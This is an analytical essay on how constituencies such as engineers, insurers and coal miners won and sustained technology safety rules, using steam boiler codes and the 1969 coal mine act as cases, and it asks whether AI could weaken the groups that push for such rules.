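# Which social groups have won technology safety rules, and whether AI weakens them

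## How a group turns a danger into a rule

Technology safety rules are the laws, technical codes and contract terms that require people who build or run a machine to keep it from hurting others. In the United States, boilers, coal mines, factories and cars all came under such rules over the past century and a half. Legislatures and agencies wrote most of them, usually because engineers, insurers, miners, unions and consumer advocates pressed for them. Some of these groups then monitored the rules for decades. Artificial intelligence again raises the problem of how to get safety rules, and it may also leave the groups that would ask for them with fewer members, less money and less bargaining power. How much that matters depends on how a group gets a safety rule and why most people with a good reason to want one never organize to get it.

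### Constituency, resources and leverage

A constituency is a group of people, such as miners, engineers or parents, who share a stake in a rule and can act on it politically. Its resources are whatever it can use to gain political influence, including members, money, staff, expertise and public trust. Leverage is the ability to make those who refuse its demands worse off. Workers can strike, an injured customer can sue, voters can vote a senator out of office, and engineers can withhold their expertise.

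Groups with more resources often have more leverage, but not always. *Power resource theory and the 21st century US labor movement* (Milkman, 2024) reviews several decades of research on what gives workers power, including the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between the power workers get from forming organizations and the power they get from their place in the economy. Beverly Silver, another sociologist, then described workers in tightly integrated production, where a stoppage at one key point can halt work far beyond it. Such workers need not be rich or numerous. In an interview, *The Power of Disruption* (Minnite, 2015), the political scientist Frances Fox Piven made a similar point about domestic workers. Nannies and maids in New York or London earn little, but if they stay home, the lawyers and accountants who employ them may have to stay home too.

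Some rich groups also fail to get their way. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) studied 98 randomly chosen national policy issues and more than 1,200 organizations active on them. Groups with more resources were no more likely to end up on the winning side. The American Bankers Association, for example, had money, lobbyists and contacts in every congressional district, but it tried for decades to stop credit unions from expanding and mostly lost. Credit unions had a small-town image and a federal regulator whose main job was to keep them sound. One banking lobbyist complained that "no one wants to tax mom and pop." *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a later book on the same issues, reported that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy.

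The evidence supports only the claim that a group's leverage can't be inferred from its budget. Money may still matter. Poorer citizen groups often sided with wealthy businesses, so the two sides had similar means on many issues, and current policy already reflects what the wealthy won earlier. Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* (2013) summarized a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists, which found no benefit from money alone but linked it to tactics associated with success. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) pointed to a major study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page that reached a different conclusion about political influence.

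### Why most victims never organize

Suppose a hazard costs 10 million people $10 each, or $100 million in total. A rule that removes it would cost one firm $50 million, so society would gain $50 million overall. Suppose also that a campaign for the rule would cost $5 million and would be certain to succeed if it raised the money. If the victims split that cost equally, each would pay 50 cents to avoid a $10 loss.

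Even so, no victim has a reason to pay for the campaign. Each gets the $10 if the rule passes, whether or not they gave anything, and no single contribution decides the outcome. A dollar given to the campaign yields $20 of benefit for the group, but the giver's share is one ten-millionth of that, or two ten-thousandths of a cent. The firm, by contrast, keeps the full benefit of resisting, so it could spend $49 million on a successful fight and still do better than by complying.

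This is the problem of collective action, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous in 1965. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry, Olson (2008) explained that the problem arises because nobody can exclude people who don't contribute from the benefit. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of what they achieve for the group, and in a group of a million, each gets a millionth, so the incentive to act shrinks as the group grows and vanishes in very large groups. Olson observed that no major country has an organization to which most consumers belong, and that the unemployed have not organized anywhere. The problem can arise even when a rule's benefits far exceed its costs. OpenStax's *Special interest politics*, a textbook chapter, imagines a clean-air rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and brings about 340 million Americans an average of $10 each. The benefits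 total $3.4 billion, more than forty times the costs, but only the companies have a reason to hire lobbyists.

Olson saw two solutions to this problem. One is to keep the group small, because a few large firms can bargain with one another and each notices if another shirks. The other is to use what he called selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or penalize only those who don't. Unions have used picket lines and the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of the job. Associations of physicians and lawyers offer journals, certification, referrals and insurance. American farm organizations took their dues out of the rebates that farm cooperatives paid to members.

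None of these devices has much to do with safety. People join for the job or the certificate, but when a hazard appears, the organization can spend some of its money and staff time on a campaign for a safety rule that could never have raised the money by itself. If the original reason to join disappears, the organization also loses its capacity to push for safety. Olson also thought that selective incentives favor well-placed groups. Physicians and lawyers usually organized before labor unions did, and skilled workers before unskilled ones.

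However, people organize more than Olson's theory predicts. By about 1990 the Sierra Club had 553,246 members, up from 180,000 in 1980, even though clean air is a nearly pure shared benefit. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, a 1998 essay on environmental law, Melnick attributed part of this to calendars and group discounts, foundation grants, and legal fees that groups collected under environmental statutes. But he thought that in the long run such groups depend on members' belief in the cause, and he judged Olson's model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete." He also thought that groups that depend on conviction tend to preach apocalypse and demonize their opponents.

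### Who pays and who benefits

Olson's argument concerns who can organize. The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked a related question, where a rule's costs and benefits fall. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on his 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test the theory of "capture", which holds that regulators end up serving the firms they regulate. He thought the theory misguided. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book, sets out the four kinds of politics that Wilson proposed instead. Most of the examples below come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter that adapts Wilson's scheme.

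| Type of politics | Who pays | Who benefits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Nearly everyone, a little each | A small group | Price supports for sugar growers |
| Interest group | A small group | Another small group | Employers against unions over workplace hazards |
| Majoritarian | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | The creation of Social Security in 1935 |
| Entrepreneurial | A small group | Nearly everyone, a little each | The 1966 car safety law, Wilson's standard case |

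Safety rules usually belong in the bottom row. A dangerous product puts a small risk on everyone who uses it, and the people it will hurt don't know in advance who they are. The Princeton chapter gives the example of future victims of gun violence. The manufacturer knows that a rule would affect it and can estimate how much it would cost. According to the chapter, a proposal usually fails when only its opponents have organized. Workplace hazards are the main exception, because they fall on a known set of people who see each other every day and may already have a union.

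DeLong noted a crucial question from another reviewer, the legal scholar Peter Schuck, about what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. That is a serious gap for any new technology, and certainly for AI, where estimates of both the harm and the cost of preventing it vary enormously. The Princeton chapter objects instead that politics itself shapes who bears the costs and who benefits, so it sorts issues by whether each side has organized. An issue can then change rows, as air pollution did once environmental groups had grown strong enough to fight industry on roughly equal terms.

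### Ways past the obstacle

The most familiar way a danger becomes a rule is through a disaster. A train wreck or a bridge collapse draws public attention to a hazard that people had been ignoring, and legislators begin to worry about the next election. Opponents of a rule know that this attention fades quickly. According to the Princeton chapter, they usually try to delay by asking for more study and warning against deciding while emotions are high.

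Somebody therefore has to use the opening while it lasts. This can be a policy entrepreneur, a person who puts time and reputation into a cause on behalf of people who have not organized. Melnick borrowed an account of how this works from the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold, who based it on the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Nader did not organize consumers, which Arnold thought nearly impossible. He labeled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, reporters spread the labels, and challengers used them against incumbents. After a few successes, the threat alone gave Nader leverage without members. Environmental groups copied the method with a "Dirty Dozen" list of the legislators with the worst records.

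Elected politicians can also play this part. In 1970 President Nixon proposed binding national air standards, partly to get ahead of Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency. Muskie responded with a tougher bill that required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars. Melnick added that such campaigns work best when advocates can promise benefits to nearly everyone and make outsiders or big business pay for them.

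An existing organization can win a rule without a disaster or a famous advocate, because it has already solved Olson's collective action problem for some other purpose. Unlike a crowd of angry citizens, a union or professional society that loses this year still has dues and staff to try again next year.

Finally, part of the industry may come to support the rule. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article from his time as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. His *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that durable social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists supply the public reason and monitor enforcement, while the bootleggers supply money and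 care about the details. His best case was a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act that required costly scrubbers, devices that clean exhaust gas, at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Both the producers of dirty eastern coal and most environmental groups were delighted.

Melnick accepted the metaphor but thought the bootleggers were usually junior partners, who neither start a policy nor keep it going for long once the Baptists lose power. Melnick has the stronger argument about how rules begin. The eastern coal interests could not have won without environmentalists, and American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals were slow to back the treaty against them, despite the profits it offered. But firms may matter more later. Suppose a rule raises the price of a product by $5. A firm that can comply for $3 a unit gains $2 a unit, and a firm that needs $8 loses $3.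 Firms often learn whether they gain or lose only after the rule has been in force for some time. Those that have paid to comply then have a reason to want it enforced against those that have not.

### Three tests of durability

Political durability is how well a rule survives after the people who won it have moved on or weakened. The tests are whether the law is still in place, whether anyone enforces it, and whether anyone updates it. A rule can do well on one of these and badly on another.

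Keeping a law on the books is the easiest step, because the obstacles that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. Leech and colleagues give the example of an American tax on telephone service, which began in 1898 as a luxury tax to help pay for the Spanish-American War. In 2000 nearly 100 groups wanted it gone, no organized group defended it, and the House voted to abolish it with two members against. The tax survived because the Senate ran out of time.

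Many rules weaken in enforcement. The political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose 1955 book Melnick summarized, thought that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. They start out as crusaders, but then the public loses interest, and the officials, left to face the industry alone, come to prefer good relations with it. The test also has to include whom the enforcement serves. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes from 1938, enforced its rules energetically until the late 1970s, but for the benefit of the airlines, by keeping out new competitors. Bernstein thought the decline was inevitable, but later events suggest otherwise. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s had read his theory, and they wrote environmental laws with strict deadlines, close court review, and a right for citizens to sue, which Melnick concluded largely succeeded.

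Updating a rule is the most demanding step for its constituency. Yandle (1983) pointed out that technical change can make a rule obsolete, as microwave and satellite links did to the regulation of the telephone monopoly. A safety rule written for one generation of machines may do little to make the next one safe, and revising it can mean repeating the whole political fight, often without a disaster to build support. One answer comes from Wansley (2019), who argued in *Virtuous Capture* that when powerful interests block a justified rule, legislators may do best to create or strengthen groups that will profit from it in the long run and then defend it.

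### AI safety policy in late 2026

AI safety policy means rules to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In late 2026 it consists mainly of requirements and promises to test powerful models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and limit the release of models that look too dangerous. Most of these apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Some are law, notably in some American states and the European Union, and many are voluntary.

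Many other AI rules protect jobs, privacy or children. They can matter a great deal to the people they cover, but a contract that protects screenwriters' pay, or a law on how chatbots talk to teenagers, does little to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. The politics also differ, because workers and parents know who they are and some already belong to organizations, while the victims of an AI catastrophe could be almost anyone. The closest comparison in the Princeton chapter is asteroid defense, which no group really opposes and no group has organized well to support. Rules against AI catastrophe have equally scattered beneficiaries, but a few very rich companies would bear the cost.

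## Steam boilers: engineers and insurers write the code

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. If the plates are too weak, or the water runs so low that the fire weakens them, the vessel can burst with enough force to bring down a building. Americans spent most of the nineteenth century finding out why boilers burst and arguing over who should prevent it. They settled on a technical code that a private engineering society published in 1915 and almost every state has since written into law.

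### Steamboats and the first federal safety laws

The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. After an explosion in New York harbor killed 13 people in 1824, some members of the House wanted to ban high-pressure engines, but they had almost no information about engines or boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, and the proposal died. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed some 60 people, and the House told the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) notes that historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

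Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the work from 1831 to 1836, and his team even blew up boilers in a quarry. According to one popular theory, water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Bache's team showed that this did not happen. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into very hot steam, which many people believed caused explosions, lowered the pressure. Few people on the rivers heard about these findings. The report appeared in the Institute's journal and in a separate print run of 500. People remained confused about the causes at least until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long extracts from the report.

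The Senate had already passed a safety bill when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151 people. The House then acted too, and Congress enacted the first federal safety law. The law was weak because it required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave them no criteria, and their only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

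In 1852 Congress tried again and created the Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors the government paid. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water and pressurize it to one and a half times its working pressure. This hydrostatic test could expose weaknesses that a visual inspection would miss. The inspectors could also license engineers and pilots. Owners of western steamboats backed much of this. They wanted the government to pay for inspections, and licensing may have protected careful owners from rivals who hired cheap, untrained engineers. In return, owners got Congress to drop the 1838 provision on negligence.

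Langlois and colleagues reconstructed the traffic on the western rivers, which lets us compare risks over time. The table averages their yearly rates.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

The explosion rate had fallen by about four-fifths before the strong law passed in 1852. Boatbuilders had improved gauges and boiler plates, and a new pump kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat stood at a dock, where most explosions happened. The 1838 act had no detectable effect, but after 1852 explosions were about 63 percent below the level predicted from the earlier trend. When the economists tested for a break in 1848 or 1850, they found none, so the new pump probably doesn't explain the drop. The gap between the predicted and actual rates narrowed from 77 percent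 in 1853 to 42 percent in 1860, which suggests that the law partly brought forward an improvement that was already coming. Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research did more for safety than federal rules, but they offer little direct evidence, and the effect of the 1852 act is better supported.

The 1852 act did not end boiler explosions. In 1865, boilers on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and more than 1,500 people died.

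### Insurance that came with an inspector

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers in mills and factories. Many factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two from time to time, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB). In 1866 HSB's founders, who belonged to a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club, began to sell boiler insurance that included inspection. English engineers and insurers had worked out the idea in the 1850s.

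Boiler insurers had a financial reason to prevent explosions, because they had to pay for them. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from about 1916, Fitch gives the example of a plant with two boilers that would originally have paid $40 a year for $4,000 of cover. By his time, insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. This kept down their losses, and he warned that an insurer who saved on inspectors risked paying out far more for explosions. Inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects between 1906 and 1915, about 184,000 of them dangerous. Car insurers later had a similar financial interest in the dispute over airbags.

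But nobody had to buy a policy. In March 1881, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* published HSB's records for 1880, which list 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a California safety engineer, reports that by the early 1900s the country had 300 to 400 violent explosions a year, which killed 400 to 500 people and injured 700 to 800. The number of boilers had grown too, so each boiler may not have become more dangerous, but the figures show that private inspection left a large problem unsolved.

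Much of that problem lay outside the cities. Edward Meier, a boiler manufacturer, counted 157 explosions in cities and towns between 1886 and 1896 and 1,985 in the countryside, although the cities had far more steam power. In *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, Meier (1903) recalled that the American Boiler Manufacturers' Association had campaigned for state inspection laws in five different years in the 1890s. He complained that the people who most needed inspection opposed it most violently. The campaign failed every time because legislators feared hardship for people who made or bought portable boilers for farms and oil wells.

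### Brockton and the Massachusetts rules

In March 1905 the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shut down its newer boiler for maintenance and fired up an old one, which exploded and shot through three floors and the roof. The factory collapsed and caught fire. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. An HSB manager blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover," according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015).

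If the manager was right, better inspection would not have saved the factory. Cook describes a common flaw of this kind in boilers with lap seams, where one plate overlaps the next. Inspectors could not see the cracks in these seams. Only a rule about how manufacturers build boilers could remedy such a flaw.

Another shoe factory explosion followed in Lynn in 1906, and the governor used his inaugural address to demand action. Some manufacturers objected to "needless government interference," but Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. A five-man Board of Boiler Rules published detailed rules in 1908, as *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) recounts. They limited pressures and set requirements for parts such as rivets. Prominent machine builders and inventors had founded ASME in 1880.

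Other states and cities then wrote their own rules, which created a problem for manufacturers because a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* reports that C. E. Gorton, who chaired the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, said he had seen a boiler with 22 official stamps, and that it would have needed an extension to hold two more.

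In 1911 Meier, the president of a boiler company and by then also of ASME, proposed a single national code. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the drafting committee, which also included two professors, an insurance engineer, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 small pages.

### How a private code became public law

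ASME could not make anyone follow its code, but it could offer legislators rules they were unable to write themselves. An 1892 Senate bill on marine boilers had shown the danger of trying. Its drafters worked in private, without consulting boiler manufacturers or shipowners, and according to Meier some of their rules would have kept much of the inland and coastal fleet in port. Meier had an interest in saying so, but federal inspectors also opposed the bill.

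California's legislature instead passed a broad statute and left the details to a state commission, which appointed unpaid advisers from boiler manufacturers, large users, insurers and the unions of boilermakers and steam engineers. The commission adopted the ASME code for new boilers, effective January 1917, and printed the whole text in its own safety orders, making what had been private advice enforceable.

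The commission also used the insurers. The state did not have to inspect a boiler that an insurance company had inspected, but the company's inspectors needed a state certificate, and the company had to report any policy it canceled. An owner who lost cover because of a dangerous boiler could therefore expect a visit from the state. In 1920 HSB carried out 393,900 internal inspections and judged only 1,139 boilers uninsurable, or about one in 350. More often, the threat of losing cover gave owners a reason to repair what inspectors found. Certification also gave the state qualified inspectors to rely on, whereas AI has no comparable licensed profession.

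A national code appealed to manufacturers because it would create a single market. Western firms worried that eastern competitors would dominate that market. But according to Cook, California's leading manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and 30 percent more cheaply. The wartime boom may account for some of that.

In December 1919 a group of chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to make qualifications and enforcement uniform. Carl Myers, Ohio's chief inspector, summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp." By 1924 manufacturers had put the board's stamp on 20,000 boilers.

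Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many lives the code saved. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) reported 2,087 incidents in North America in 1996 and one injury for every 27 incidents, or about 77 injuries. That is roughly a tenth of the number of injuries in the United States alone in the early 1900s, even though the modern count also includes minor failures and other kinds of pressure vessel. The fall is probably real, though the count depends on what state officials report. It also happened as boilers came to run at much higher pressures. Typical pressures rose from about 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and by the 1930s one boiler operated at 1,800.

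The code was only one cause of the fall in boiler accidents. Electricity and internal combustion engines replaced many small boilers, while welded drums, X-ray examination and automatic flame controls improved the rest. State compensation laws also made workers' injuries more expensive for employers and their insurers.

### Whose code was it?

ASME's founders wanted to exchange technical information and meet one another. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* calls it a legend that the society began as a response to unsafe boilers. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the society's first decade, but it did not set up a boiler code committee until 1911, so it flatters the engineers to say that they saw people dying and selflessly wrote a rule to protect them. One ASME history says the society appointed the Massachusetts board, and another says the state did.

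Manufacturers had a large part in the code from the beginning. HSB wrote a set of boiler standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them the next year. The man who proposed the national code ran a boiler company. Yandle's model of bootleggers, who profit from a rule, and Baptists, who support it on principle, fits the case fairly well, though here the same people were often both. Manufacturers were also divided. Some opposed any limit on steam pressure, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME in 1914 of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company. His complaint may have been self-serving, but there was a real danger that a code could be used to hurt competitors.

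The danger became plain in 1971. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a short time delay so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake. Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive vice president of HSB.

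They drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin because he was chairman, so he answered a question he had helped write. His reply condemned time delays. An ASME employee signed it without checking it, and it went out on ASME stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code. ASME later investigated and cleared everyone involved, and James's role came out only when he testified before the Senate in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value.

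In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.*, held ASME liable under antitrust law. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that an organization must answer for officials who act with its apparent authority, because only the organization can put safeguards in place. Three justices dissented. Justice Powell pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about this code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the nonprofit to ruinous damages.

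That defense is weak because the episode seems not to have been a single lapse. In a 1973 memo, a McDonnell & Miller executive urged the company to keep James because of his skill at getting code committees to "legislate" in its favor, and called this a planned strategy that had helped it win more than 70 percent of the market. The executive may have exaggerated James's value, but the memo is strong evidence that at least one firm had treated seats on code committees as a commercial asset for years. It doesn't show that the code made boilers less safe, and the Court noted that a delayed cutoff could meet the rule if the installer placed it high enough. The strategy harmed competition and any inventor with a better safety device. After the scandal, ASME began to publish its written interpretations so that outsiders could check them.

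### The code today

The code does very well on the first test of durability. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states have adopted at least part of it. The National Board's *Tabulation of ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Codes* (2024) shows that 48 require the section on power boilers, the high-pressure kind, while Wyoming requires only the sections on other pressure vessels. Idaho, however, adopted the code in its 1997 rules but has no requirement in the 2024 table. A state's requirement can also leave some boilers uncovered. Alabama, which passed its law only in 2000, exempts boilers on farms, at public utilities and, if they are insured, in manufacturing.

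Public and private inspectors still share enforcement. Alaska, for example, accepts inspections by insurance companies in place of its own, and insurers must tell the state if they suspend cover because a boiler is dangerous. Owners pay fees for inspections and certificates, so the work does not depend entirely on legislators' continued interest. Unlike in 1838, the fees go to a state department, and inspectors have detailed standards to apply. Staffing is a weaker point. In 1997 the National Board argued that its figures would help justify more resources for any inspection program short of staff or money.

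The code has had more support for updates than most safety rules. More than 800 volunteers revise it, and it has grown from 114 pages to 28 books. ASME also earns fees from code publications and services, which gives it a reason to keep the code current even when no disaster has alarmed the public.

But a new edition binds nobody until a state adopts it. Washington adopts the current edition and makes it mandatory 12 months after the state's boiler board approves it. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Incorporation of National Standards* excludes later editions, so Illinois must write a new rule to adopt each one, as it did in April 2026. Alaska was still using the 2013 edition in late 2022. Delays are longer for ASME's separate standard on boiler controls. National Board (2026) lists New Mexico with the 1998 edition and Louisiana with the 2004 edition. Low water was among the leading causes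 of boiler incidents in the 1990s, so an outdated rule on controls may matter more than an outdated rule on plates and rivets.

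## Coal mines: the 1969 strike and what happened as the union shrank

Coal miners did much to win their own safety law. Underground, they face explosions, roof falls and heavy machinery, and breathing dust for many years can scar their lungs, a disease called black lung. Many belonged to a union, the United Mine Workers of America (UMWA). In 1969 about 40,000 West Virginia miners defied their union leaders and struck for better safety laws, and by the end of the year the country had its first strict federal law on mine safety and health. The union has since lost most of its mines, so we can use coal to see how a safety rule fares when the group behind it weakens.

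### Sixty years of weak laws

Mine disasters had led to laws before, but coal operators had lobbied effectively to weaken them, according to Ken Hechler's e-WV encyclopedia entry, *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation*. Hechler was a West Virginia congressman and a leader of the 1969 campaign. After a 1907 explosion killed at least 361 miners at Monongah, West Virginia, Congress created the Bureau of Mines, which soon concentrated on coal production. In 1951 a disaster killed 119 miners at West Frankfort, Illinois, and Congress passed a bill with so many loopholes that President Truman denounced its shortcomings as he signed it.

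### Farmington, the doctors and the strike

On November 20, 1968, a mine at Farmington, West Virginia, exploded and killed 78 miners. Television covered the disaster nationwide. Ken Hechler, a congressman from the state, paid for the miners' widows and hundreds of working miners to travel to the Capitol.

Three physicians, I. E. Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, held rallies throughout the coalfields and testified before committees of Congress. In the spring of 1969 about 40,000 West Virginia miners went on strike without their union's authorization to demand effective health and safety laws. The same year, West Virginia let miners claim compensation for black lung for the first time.

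In Washington, David Finnegan of Hechler's staff and Gary Sellers, who worked for Ralph Nader, helped draft the strongest bill they could and lobbied for it. Phillip Burton, a San Francisco congressman with no coalfield in his district, gave them important help. President Nixon signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on December 30, 1969. Hechler recalled that Nixon did so reluctantly and criticized the provisions on black lung. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which now enforces the law, quotes Nixon on its page *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969* as calling it "a crucially needed step forward."

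### What the act required

The act required federal inspectors to visit every underground coal mine four times a year and every surface mine twice a year, without warning. They could close a mine if they found a hazard that threatened lives. Operators had to pay a fine for any violation and faced criminal penalties for willful ones. They also had to use electrical equipment that did not give off sparks, and to improve ventilation, roof supports and the detection of methane, the gas that caused many explosions.

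The act also limited the coal dust in the air miners breathed and set up federal benefits for victims of black lung. It protected the jobs of miners who reported unsafe conditions, which could matter a great deal for enforcement because miners are underground on days when no inspector is there.

Accidents killed 260 coal miners in 1970 and 16 in 2014, a fall of 94 percent. The workforce shrank by much less than that, so mining became far safer. Mining methods also changed over those 44 years, so the improvement wasn't all due to the act. Enforcement also varied with the administration. Hechler wrote that Nixon's appointees weakened it, and that it improved noticeably after 1994, when President Clinton put the West Virginian J. Davitt McAteer in charge of the agency.

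### Who contributed what

The explosion at Farmington gave reformers an opening, but it does not explain why the law was strong. Explosions at Monongah, which killed more than four times as many miners, and West Frankfort, which killed about 50% more, both led to weak laws. Television may account for some of the difference. But the law also limited dust and provided benefits for miners with lung disease. If Congress had responded only to Farmington, we would expect the law to cover only explosion hazards such as methane, sparks and poor ventilation.

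The doctors and the strikers probably did the most to win those parts. The doctors knew what dust did to the lungs and could explain it to miners, and then to Congress. The strikers had leverage because they could stop much of the coal production in a state that depended on it. The strike most directly affected the state's compensation law. Congress finished the federal act more than six months after the strike, so the strike alone can't have forced Congress to act, though it gave members from coal states a strong reason to take dust seriously.

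The allies in Congress turned this pressure into a detailed law. Truman's complaint about the 1951 bill shows how much could go wrong at that stage. However, the main evidence that Hechler's office was important is his own account, which may overstate its role.

The union's role is harder to judge. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013) cites a history of the UMWA that credits organized labor with an instrumental role in passing the act. Three of the eleven points in the union's first constitution, from 1890, called for better safety and health. But Hechler stressed that the miners defied their leaders. Both accounts can be right, because the union was more than its leadership. It had organized these miners long before 1969, mostly for other purposes, and they knew how to strike together.

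This helps explain how the miners overcame Olson's collective action problem. Each striker gave up pay for a law that would protect every miner, including those who stayed at work. But miners depend on one another underground, and many lived in mining towns where people remembered past explosions and where anyone who kept working during the strike would have had to face their neighbors.

### Were union mines safer?

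After 1969 the union could also help enforce the law in the mines. By the 1980s the UMWA had safety staff in Washington, regional representatives and a health and safety committee at each mine. Committee members accompanied federal inspectors and did their own inspections. Under the union's contract with the main operators' association, they could shut down a dangerous section of the mine in extreme cases.

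Contrary to what one would therefore expect, the early studies did not find fewer injuries at union mines. Two studies of data from 1973 to 1975 reported more disabling injuries at union mines than at comparable nonunion ones. A National Research Council study of 1978 to 1980 concluded that union status and injuries were unrelated. A study of 213 mines in eastern Kentucky and western Virginia in 1978 again found more injuries at the union mines, including serious ones.

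Morantz, a law professor at Stanford, suspected that part of the answer was which injuries got reported. A nonunion miner with a bad back may keep quiet for fear of losing the job, while a union miner may feel free to report it, or even to exaggerate it. An amputation is hard to hide, and a death almost impossible. If union mines were safer but also reported more of their injuries, they would look worst on minor injuries and best on deaths.

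She tested this on 2,645 underground mines producing bituminous coal, the most common kind, between 1993 and 2010. For each quarter, she compared injuries per hour worked at union and nonunion mines, adjusting for the mine's size, age, productivity, district, past injuries and past penalties, among other things. Because deaths are rarer, she compared them by year. The table gives her main estimates, starting with the injuries that are easiest to leave out of the records.

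| Type of injury | Rate at union mines compared with similar nonunion mines |
|---|---|
| Nontraumatic, such as strains from repeated motion | 35% higher |
| All injuries | 15% higher |
| Traumatic, such as fractures, burns and amputations | 24% lower |
| Deaths | 65% lower |

The pattern is what she expected, but the last two estimates are uncertain. The plausible range is 14 to 32 percent for traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent for deaths. The range for deaths is wider because all these mines together had only 353 deaths in 18 years.

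It is also hard to know whether the union caused the difference. Union mines were much larger, averaging the equivalent of 193 full-time workers against 58 at nonunion mines, and their miners tended to be older. Morantz could adjust for mine size but not for miners' age or experience. Most scholars think dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, which would hide some of the union's benefit. But the comparison could also overstate that benefit if the most careless operators are the best at keeping unions out.

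A better test would compare the same mine with and without a union, but only 164 mines in Morantz's main analysis gained or lost one. These mines had about 62 percent fewer deaths in their union years, but no significant difference in traumatic injuries. Morantz put little weight on this comparison because more than half of them had gone through a major disruption, such as a new owner or a collapse in production, around the time they changed. The study is good evidence that fewer miners died at union mines in this period, but weaker evidence that the union was the reason.

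From 1993 to 1998, union mines had only slightly fewer traumatic injuries than nonunion mines, and the difference could have been chance. From 1999 they had about a third fewer. The advantage appeared only at larger mines, where a union can more easily run an active safety committee. When Morantz applied a method like that of the 1978 study to her own data, the results were similar to her main ones, which suggests that the older studies were right that the union made little difference in the 1970s.

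Morantz thought the most likely explanation was that the union needed time to train people. Conflict was constant in the 1970s, with 414 strikes at bituminous mines in 1978 alone. Richard Trumka, who became the union's president in 1982, put money into training safety committees, and one union official told Morantz that building a safety culture can take a generation. The union may still have improved safety before then. The 1969 act protected miners at both union and nonunion mines, so comparing the two can't measure its benefit.

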